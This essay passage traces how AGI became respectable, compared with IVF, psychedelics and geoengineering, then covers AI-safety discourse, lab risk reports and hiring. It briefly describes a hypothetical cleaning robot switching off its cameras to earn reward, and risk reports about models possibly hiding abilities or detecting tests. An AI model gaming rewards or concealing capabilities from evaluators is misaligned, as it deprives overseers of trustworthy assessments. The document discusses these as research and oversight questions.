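Public funding for psychedelic research came late. A review cited by Passie and van Elk found that the US National Institutes of Health funded no psychedelic clinical trials between 2006 and 2020, so early researchers depended on donors. Companies entered the field about ten years after the Johns Hopkins study. Compass Pathways, founded in 2016, listed its shares in New York in 2020, and its early backers included Peter Thiel, who had also invested in DeepMind. Many psychedelic companies' share prices later collapsed. Passie and van Elk attribute this partly to the lack of strong, lasting effects and the difficulty of patenting a drug or a therapy.

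Respectability let companies apply for approval, but it did not make regulators lenient. In June 2024, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered Lykos Therapeutics' application to treat post-traumatic stress disorder with MDMA (ecstasy). They voted 9 to 2 that the company had not shown that the treatment worked and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024). The FDA refused approval that August and asked for another large trial.

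Most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, so their expectations might explain some of the improvement. Scientific American's *FDA's Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts* notes that many other trials have this problem. The FDA's letter, which it published a year later, concentrated on faults more specific to Lykos. The company had not recorded the drug's pleasant effects as adverse events, although they matter for judging its potential for abuse. Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics' MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)* reports that Lykos also had too little evidence that the benefits lasted, and that many participants had taken MDMA before, which suggested a biased sample. MAPS (2025), the advocacy group that had developed the treatment, replied that the refusal prolonged "four decades of unnecessary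 suffering". The delay harms patients if the treatment works, but the FDA thought Lykos had failed to establish that it does.

Political pressure then favoured faster access to psychedelic drugs. On 18 April 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (White House, 2026). It told the FDA to give priority vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it set aside at least $50 million to support state programmes. The podcaster Joe Rogan attended the signing and described how quickly the president had taken up the idea (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). The FDA soon issued three vouchers, two of them for psilocybin, and for the first time allowed an American trial of a derivative of ibogaine, a hallucinogen from an African shrub. Four FDA officials later wrote that the country's mental health crisis warranted faster access (Angell,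 2026, *FDA Officials Lay Out Plan To Make Psychedelic Therapies Available To Patients*).

Compass completed its application for psilocybin on 9 November 2026. *NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in the company's second large trial, 39 percent of patients who received two full doses had improved by at least a quarter on a standard depression scale after six weeks, and kept that improvement for at least six months. Depression trials usually count only an improvement of at least half as a response, so this threshold was fairly low. A nonprofit, the Usona Institute, may have applied earlier. *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026) calls it a "dark horse" in the race for the first approval.

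The vouchers offered a review within one or two months, but Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the programme. The government's health department says the programme continues. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) explains that the applications may now go through the standard process, which typically takes 10 to 12 months. By late November the FDA had not approved any classic psychedelic, and an approved one would still need a new legal classification before anyone could sell it.

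Australia moved sooner with less evidence. In July 2023 it became the first country to let psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin and MDMA nationally. Its regulator had announced the decision only eight months after rejecting the idea on an expert panel's advice. Barber and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to lobbying by a well-connected philanthropic organization. Almost all the researchers they had interviewed, including the most optimistic, were worried about hype. They remembered that overconfidence had helped to end the first wave of research, and feared that a badly run trial could end the second. Researchers therefore still had a reason to be careful after the stigma faded, but they could not make politicians and investors share their caution.

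### Geoengineering and a Nobel laureate

The people who discouraged talk of solar geoengineering were mostly climate scientists. Jessica Wan of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography said the subject had been "pretty taboo for a long time", typically because people saw it as a way to deter cuts in emissions (O'Callaghan, 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). A scientist could believe the method would work and still think it wrong to discuss, because the discussion itself might do harm. This disapproval was therefore much closer to a taboo in the strict sense than the ridicule AGI researchers remember.

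The taboo on solar geoengineering was never complete. In SRM360's collection of retrospective essays, *Different Takes*, the political scientist Ina Möller notes that in 1965 scientific advisers to the American president suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans. In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences discussed putting particles in the stratosphere and mirrors in space, and argued that such methods might be cheaper than widespread cuts in emissions.

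Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer, made the subject of solar geoengineering much harder to avoid. His 2006 essay *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* described a dilemma. Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide, about half of which turns into tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Cleaning up the sulphur pollution protects people's health but removes some of the cooling. Crutzen proposed studying whether a smaller amount of sulphur, placed high in the stratosphere, could replace the lost cooling. He thought it best if emissions cuts made the scheme unnecessary, but called that hope "a pious wish".

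Some scientists thought publishing Crutzen's essay would be irresponsible. Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, reported a sceptical reaction before it had appeared. Crutzen said he had doubted such schemes himself until two years earlier, and had turned to them out of "desperation" at the lack of international action. The journal, *Climatic Change*, printed the essay with six commentaries. Mark Lawrence, an atmospheric scientist, titled his "The Geoengineering Dilemma: To Speak or Not to Speak". Kiehl (2006) asked in the subtitle of *Geoengineering climate Change* whether the idea treated the symptom over the cause. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, supported research but wanted oversight of any use. Outside the journal, Monbiot (2006), in *No Quick Fix*, argued that the only responsible course was to cut emissions, and that re-engineering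 the planet could bring a catastrophe as great as the one it was meant to prevent.

Research grew quickly afterwards. Ben Kravitz, who coordinates a project comparing climate models of geoengineering, recalls in SRM360's collection that when he entered the field in 2007, he read every paper published on it in a couple of days. Govindasamy Bala, who published one of the first climate simulations of the idea in 2000, remembers that the number of publications then "went through the roof". These are recollections rather than counts, but the literature has clearly grown, since it now supports several assessment reports and large national research programmes.

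Crutzen's contribution to this growth is less certain. Möller cites the historian James Fleming, who dates the renewed interest to 2003 and 2004, when American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department organized workshops and reports. She thinks these were probably at least as important as the essay, but that Crutzen's reputation made him an ideal figurehead. Declan Fahy, who studies scientists as public figures, gives the essay more weight. He also points to Crutzen's reputation, arguing that others had already said similar things and that the essay mattered because a Nobel laureate had written it. In Granovetter's terms, some researchers already had low thresholds, and Crutzen's support had as much influence on them as the support of many other people.

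Crutzen, the most famous advocate of research, had won a Nobel Prize for explaining how ozone breaks down, which may be why so many people trusted him to raise the possibility of solar geoengineering. His authority did not depend on evidence that the method was safe. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had shown that sulphate particles in the stratosphere can cool the planet, but they also damage ozone. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Jülich Researchers Warn Against Geoengineering*, researchers estimated in 2008 that a continuous injection of the kind Crutzen had described would delay the recovery of the ozone hole by 30 to 70 years.

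Computer models became acceptable well before outdoor experiments did. A Harvard team planned an experiment called SCoPEx, which would have released up to about two kilograms of particles from a balloon to see how they behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the whole project, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024 without a single flight.

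Opponents also organized against research itself. In January 2022 academics launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that asks governments to refuse public funding for developing the technology and to ban outdoor experiments. Hundreds of researchers signed it. In 2024 and 2025 Tennessee and Florida passed laws against geoengineering, partly because of the unrelated conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on people.

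Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency still committed about £57 million in May 2025 to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. That October Stardust Solutions, a startup developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million from investors. It had taken 19 years from Crutzen's essay for the field to attract a large private investment. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a summit on intervening in the climate, and describes the field as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

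Academics have remained more cautious than the newer participants. Lawrence observes that research on ethics, politics and public opinion has accompanied the technical work since the first large funding programmes, which is unusual for a major technology. But Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags. However, a researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) concluded that rogue players were unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

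### How AGI compares

| | IVF | Psychedelic medicine | Solar geoengineering | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the stigma | Doctors, scientists and religious critics | Governments, then universities and funders | Climate scientists | Other AI researchers |
| Proof before respectability | Yes, a healthy baby | Partial: promising trials, but no approved classic psychedelic in the US | No, only models and volcanic eruptions | Partial: impressive systems, but none that researchers agreed was AGI |
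| How fast money followed | A private clinic within two years of the first birth | Companies about ten years after the 2006 study | Large private investment after 19 years | Google bought DeepMind four years after its founding; most large companies waited until 2023 or later |
| Outside regulator | A licensing authority in Britain; looser oversight in the US | Drug regulators must approve each treatment | No dedicated international body | No body whose approval a company needs to pursue the goal |
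| Who bears the risk | Patients and their children | Trial participants and patients | Everyone, including countries with no say | Users and workers, and everyone if the gravest warnings are right |
| Reversibility | Clinics can stop, but harm to a child may be permanent | Regulators can withdraw a drug, though some patients may suffer lasting harm | The particles fall out within about two years, but a sudden stop would cause rapid warming | Companies can stop training, but cannot recall published models or methods |

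AGI became respectable through a mix of all three routes: authority, reframing and results. Google's purchase of DeepMind and Bostrom's book gave it authority, as Crutzen's essay did for geoengineering. OpenAI reframed the goal as a way to protect humanity. DeepMind and OpenAI produced results throughout, from AlphaGo to GPT-4, though none of these systems was the AGI they had promised.

IVF is the most flattering comparison for AI companies, because critics predicted monsters and the first baby was healthy. But Louise Brown's birth clearly showed that IVF had worked, whereas in September 2026 OpenAI's president left it to readers to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Most doctors and funders also accepted IVF after it had worked, while companies declared AGI a goal before they had built it. Because each IVF pregnancy resembles the last, a thousand healthy births are good evidence about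 the next one. A thousand safe uses of one AI system are much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, which may be able to do things the earlier system could not.

The comparison with psychedelics fails mainly because the companies earn money differently. Compass could not sell psilocybin in the United States without FDA approval, so it had to meet an outside standard of proof. OpenAI and Google could sell each model as they built it, and the revenue and publicity made the goal of AGI more believable. Psychedelic researchers also became respectable by claiming less than their predecessors had, and their claims about depression or trauma were narrow enough for a trial to contradict. AI companies instead kept the most general version of their aim and added a moral purpose to it.

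Geoengineering looks most like AGI in the size of the possible harm and the lack of a regulator, but the two taboos had different causes. Most people who ridiculed AGI thought it was impossible for the foreseeable future, and better results could change their minds. Many opponents of geoengineering object because they think it might work, so a successful experiment would not reassure them. This may explain why AGI went from ridicule to corporate strategy in about the time it took geoengineering to go from one essay to a contested summit. AGI also has a stronger commercial incentive, because an unfinished project can produce a useful chatbot, while there are hardly any customers for unfinished geoengineering.

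These histories can't show how often a disreputable technology becomes respectable, because all three were chosen for having at least partly done so. A fair estimate would require listing everything that scientists considered disreputable in, say, 1970, and counting how much of it later gained acceptance. Some failures are easy to find. Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel Prizes, spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C against cancer, but controlled trials found no benefit and most doctors remained unconvinced. Cold fusion had the support of respected chemists and a lot of early publicity, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Technical success doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Mammals have been cloned and children have been born from edited embryos, but human cloning and heritable genome editing are still widely condemned.

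## What open pursuit did to talk about AI safety

In the 2000s, people who wanted to build AGI and people who warned about it both risked ridicule. Anyone who warns that AGI could be catastrophic assumes that somebody can build it, so a listener who finds that goal absurd will think the danger is absurd too. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both problems were too remote to deserve anyone's time.

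People in the field could also resent warnings for reasons unrelated to doubts about the technology. Someone who says that a field's work may kill people accuses colleagues of recklessness, and may frighten funders or attract regulators. Better results in AI could end the ridicule without reducing this resentment, and could even increase it, since people with working systems have more to lose.

### From reassurance to an open letter

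In 2008 the president of AAAI, the field's main American association, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. They met the following February at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of altering genes in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), by the panel's co-chairs, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent successors, and about any large-scale loss of control. It associated such ideas with futurists and science-fiction writers. One group of panellists suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists".

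That comfort came mostly from disbelief in the danger. The biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained the ability to modify genetic material, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. Still, the panel was willing to discuss the danger. Its members wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some asked for a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion". A worried researcher could have cited the panel to support technical work, but hardly to justify raising an alarm.

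Six years later, Bart Selman, one of the co-chairs, described the panel's mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk in Puerto Rico. He wrote that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that panellists had found them too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. If he was right, technical progress had weakened both stigmas.

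Selman gave the talk at a meeting in San Juan in January 2015, organized by the newly founded Future of Life Institute. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific committee, so people who had set out to build AGI helped to plan a discussion of its dangers. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a session on how and when people might create human-level AI and another on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the second, and Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel. The organizers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission, so professors could discuss the subject seriously with little risk to their reputations.

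An open letter followed within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported over 70 initial signatories, and thousands more people signed later. The signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jensen Huang. The letter's wording helps to explain why support was so broad. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research on making AI do "what we want" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", but did not mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI.

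People could therefore sign the letter without agreeing that AI might escape human control. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which was deciding whether to fund work on the problem, couldn't tell how many signatories believed it might. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) argues that there was reason for concern either way. If the signatories did believe it, their opinion was evidence of the risk. If they didn't, they had signed without any public caveat, even though the list of research topics accompanying the letter included loss of control. That suggested that the people best placed to examine the question hadn't done so.

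That December, AAAI's magazine printed the letter under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), including both chairs of the 2009 panel. Conn (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, recalled that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year and that this "all changed quickly". The institute had reason to favor this account, and surveys from 2012 and 2013 had already found some private concern. Researchers' willingness to put their names to that concern probably changed fastest.

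### A cleaning robot instead of an apocalypse

The next year, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a way to discuss safety that did not require anyone to believe in AGI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", meaning those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The paper's own example was an office cleaning robot.

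"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five ways the designers of a cleaning robot could fail. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess. If it earns rewards for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. It might throw away somebody's phone because asking the owner every time would take too long. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

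The robot that switches off its cameras has the same flaw as the best-known machine in Bostrom's book, an AI that manages a paperclip factory and converts the Earth into paperclips. Both pursue exactly the goal they have, but that goal is slightly wrong. But a graduate student could test a small version of the robot's problem on a computer and publish the result. The work would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI, so sceptical colleagues had no reason to ridicule it.

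Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom, expected the problems to grow as systems became more capable, and gave a scientific reason for their choice of examples, so it would be too simple to call this self-censorship. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been at the Puerto Rico meeting. The drawback of their approach was that "AI safety" now covered both broken vases and the end of humanity, and someone who used the term did not have to say which they meant. Researchers could join the field without ever discussing extinction, and companies could point to their safety research without admitting that they feared anything worse than an accident.

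### The statement of 2023

Extinction was still an awkward subject in the spring of 2023. When a reporter asked at a White House press conference whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone, the press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) recounts the exchange and discusses why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger. Krueger, an AI researcher himself, admitted that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime.

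That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Legg. Eric Horvitz, whose panel had reported in 2009 that scientists were comfortable overall, also signed.

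The Center for AI Safety intended its *Statement on AI Risk* to change what people felt able to say, undoing what Kuran called preference falsification. The accompanying text explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share those concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). In a magazine article excerpted by The Living Library, he said that the centre chose "extinction" over "existential risk" because the vaguer phrase could mean many things to different people.

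The warning quickly became respectable. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it almost word for word to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a critical review of research on AI and existential risk. Companies' ambitions to build AGI remained respectable too, perhaps because the May statement, unlike the March letter, did not ask the laboratories to stop anything. Its signatories agreed that a danger deserved priority, without saying who was creating it or what anyone should give up. Fortune (2023) observed that Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking technical nuance, then signed the much shorter May statement, which did not call for a pause.

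The warning may even have made the goal more respectable. Before 2023, a person who said that AGI might kill everyone sounded like an opponent of building it. Once the heads of three laboratories had said so, the same warning could come from someone about to train the next model, and could suggest that he was taking proper care. Katja Grace of AI Impacts told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that executives who apparently planned to build superintelligence also said it would kill us, but "they're laughing while they say it", which made it easy to feel that everything was fine. Altman had joked at a conference in June 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

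### "Better us than them"

The executives did have a serious argument for building what they feared. Its steps are:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever any single laboratory decides.
2. How well this turns out depends heavily on who leads the work.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would lead without us.
4. We can influence the outcome only by working on the most advanced systems ourselves.
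5. By joining, we reduce the danger more than we add to it through extra competition.

Altman's email to Musk in May 2015 contained the first three, with Google as the less careful rival. OpenAI added the fourth in its 2018 Charter, arguing that advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI and used the argument again. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study them. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it called its position "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

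An obvious objection to this argument is that any founder could use it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and announced xAI that July. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each could sincerely believe they would be more careful than their rivals, but they can't all be right, and each new laboratory gave later founders another rival to distrust.

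The fifth step can fail even when the newcomer is more careful. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the leading laboratory builds AGI first and 6 percent if a newcomer does, and the newcomer has a one in three chance of being first. If nothing else changes, the newcomer's arrival reduces the overall risk from 10 percent to about 8.7 percent. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry, adding three percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk rises to about 11.7 percent. In this example, the newcomer's arrival is harmful if hurrying adds more than about 1.3 points to the risk from each laboratory.

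The usual reply is that a careful competitor can also improve its rivals' habits, by publishing safety research and setting standards that others feel obliged to match. That would make the three points in the example smaller or even negative. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and OpenAI's record is discouraging. Its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but ChatGPT's success led Google to speed up.

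Critics also attack the first step, the belief that another company will build AGI if this one doesn't. The AI Now Institute argues that this belief makes the technology falsely seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands". The belief can also be self-fulfilling, if each company joins because it expects the others to. Anthropic could fairly reply that staying out in 2021 would not have stopped OpenAI or Google. But it doesn't follow that nobody could have stopped them all, and the argument gives a company no reason to oppose a limit that binds everyone. The first step was also much weaker in 2015, when few laboratories aimed to build AGI and Sutskever thought key ideas were missing.

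Even if all five steps hold, they show only that one company is better than its competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Anthropic now includes the five-step argument in its official risk assessments. Its August 2026 report has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Weighing benefits against risks is normal, but here the company estimating both also gains from the work.

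### Whether warnings advertise the product

Some critics suspect that companies talk about extinction because it helps them sell. A system that could end the world must be very powerful, so the warning can impress investors and customers. Such warnings may also help companies shape regulation. In May 2023 Altman supported government licences for developers of the largest models, and OpenAI could have met the cost of a licence more easily than a small competitor. Bareis and colleagues ask whether extinction is what another scholar called a "wishful worry", a problem people would rather have than the ones already hurting them. The AI Now Institute thinks even sincere opponents of AI encourage people to adopt the systems by calling them all-powerful, and also support the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China.

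The dates fit poorly with the charge that people warn of extinction for marketing reasons. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Legg had called AI his "number 1 risk" in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. And if talk of extinction were simply good marketing, Meta would have had reason to use it too, but nobody from Meta was among the original signatories of the 2023 statement.

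The charge is harder to dismiss as a claim about the effects of warnings, because even a sincere warning can raise a company's share price. Sincerity is also hard to judge from a statement whose signatories give up nothing by signing it. A better test is whether a company publishes information about its own products that it would rather customers and regulators did not know.

### From "safety" to "security"

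Governments began to avoid the word "safety" in early 2025. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to make weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

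The British institute's work changed less than its name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. But "security" suggests an enemy, so the word fits a warning about terrorists or China better than a warning that a company's own model might act against its makers. American officials with the second concern could no longer use "safety", the most convenient word for it.

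Some companies became more explicit in the same period. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that such behaviour would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". On the same day the company released *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Early in 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their own companies. METR described the assessment in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

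Anthropic's next reports were less reassuring, and their admissions are hard to see as advertising. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may notice more often than it thinks when they are being tested.

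METR judged Anthropic's risk reports more harshly than Anthropic did. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. On 20 October it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

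Confidently ruling out misalignment is a demanding standard, and the review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The judgement still matters for the third step of "better us than them", because a company can't use methods that might miss the danger to show that it is careful enough. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or delete parts of it, but did neither.

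Two weeks later, METR faced a firmer limit on what it could publish. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. METR could publish those conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic was thus withholding evidence about its models because of competition, which it also gives as its reason for building them.

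METR's independence is in dispute. In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like that of employees. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses those ties. Its October verdict suggests that it will criticize Anthropic in public anyway, but it can't force the company to act on the criticism.

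### Who can say what

Executives gained the most freedom to talk about the dangers of AI. By 2023 the head of an AI company could say publicly that its products might lead to human extinction without losing investors, customers or invitations to the White House. Senior researchers gained nearly as much freedom, since they could now discuss the danger and stay in the mainstream of their profession. Employees with doubts about their own company are less free to speak, because they could lose their jobs.

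Advocates who work with politicians seem to have used only part of this freedom. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that understating the danger can backfire. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill that requires annual reports. A friend who had helped draft a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, disagreed with him about how frankly to speak. But even the friend was surprised by the public figures who endorsed Soares's 2025 book on AI and extinction. People whose job was to judge what politicians would accept had apparently underestimated it, as Kuran's theory predicts when everyone judges others' views by what they say in public.

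Some criticisms of AI became harder to make effectively. Scholars can still publish on monopoly power or the policing of vulnerable groups, but Bareis and colleagues report a widespread complaint that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from such harms. People who think nobody should build AGI could once hope to shock an audience by describing the danger. Now the chief executive of a company building AGI may already have described that danger as grave and given it as the reason to let a careful company go first.

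## What open pursuit did to hiring

A company's hiring may change in three ways when it says it is building AGI. The goal may attract people who share it and put off people who think it foolish or wrong (selection). People may demand extra pay if the work embarrasses them, or accept less if they value it (compensation). Researchers may also take the stated goal as evidence that the company will keep paying for the work (signalling).

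The idea that higher pay compensates for unpleasant work goes back at least to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that the public executioner earned more, for the amount of work done, than people in any common trade, because everyone detested the job. The economist Scott Stern studied the opposite case in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He compared offers the same biologists had received from different employers and found that companies that let them publish offered roughly a quarter less pay.

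The effect on pay also depends on how many people a company needs. Suppose 5 of 100 qualified researchers would take a 20 percent pay cut to work on AGI, while the other 95 want 20 percent more to put up with the ridicule. A startup that needs four people saves money by stating the goal, but a company that needs forty must hire mostly from the 95 and pay more. Once the ridicule ends, the 95 no longer demand extra pay, but other companies start bidding for the five.

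### DeepMind's interviews

Shane Legg told TIME in 2023 that when he interviewed applicants at DeepMind, he often brought up how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose. He did this to "see how they react to it", because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking well beyond the current technology. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

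Employers and applicants both did this selecting. It favoured people who took both AGI and its dangers seriously and still wanted the job, which may help explain why so many people at the leading laboratories worry about what they are building.

But the screening did not fill DeepMind with people who believed in AGI. In 2023 about 600 people, around a quarter of the staff, belonged to an AGI discussion group that Legg had started. Membership was voluntary, and DeepMind had just merged with Google Brain, so the figure doesn't measure how many employees believed in the goal. However, a former DeepMind engineer said that most people who arrived before ChatGPT had joined "to be part of an AI research lab" (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The freedom to do research may have mattered more to them than AGI.

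Evidence that DeepMind had to pay extra because of the stigma is harder to find. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the company's staff costs had averaged about $345,000 per employee the previous year. But by then Google owned DeepMind, and every large technology company wanted deep learning specialists, including companies that had never mentioned AGI. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of that pay, if any, made up for the stigma rather than reflecting the shortage of specialists.

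### OpenAI's first hires

OpenAI recruited its first researchers before it publicly named AGI as its goal, so they joined because of the founders' private pitch and the promise of open research and good colleagues. Wired reported in 2016 that Greg Brockman had taken ten candidates to a Napa Valley winery and offered them all jobs, and that nearly all accepted. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, said he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers of two or three times what he thought he was worth.

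OpenAI's founders believed the mission attracted recruits but didn't want to rely on it alone. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission" but proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Brockman reported that the founding team received salaries of $275,000 plus some stock in Y Combinator, and that OpenAI was offering new hires $175,000 plus a bonus of $125,000. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

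OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which it had to publish as a nonprofit, gives a better idea of how much the most sought-after people were paid. It paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million, and Ian Goodfellow, who had joined in March, more than $800,000. Sutskever told The New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times as much. Goodfellow returned to Google in 2017.

At least a few people who could already afford to choose accepted lower pay to work on a mission they valued, but the mission did not make up for enough pay to staff a large laboratory. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company that could give employees a financial stake, which the nonprofit could not.

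### The contest of 2025

By 2025 the leading employers were all pursuing AGI or something close to it, and competed for researchers mostly in other ways. OODA Loop reported that Mark Zuckerberg personally approached researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

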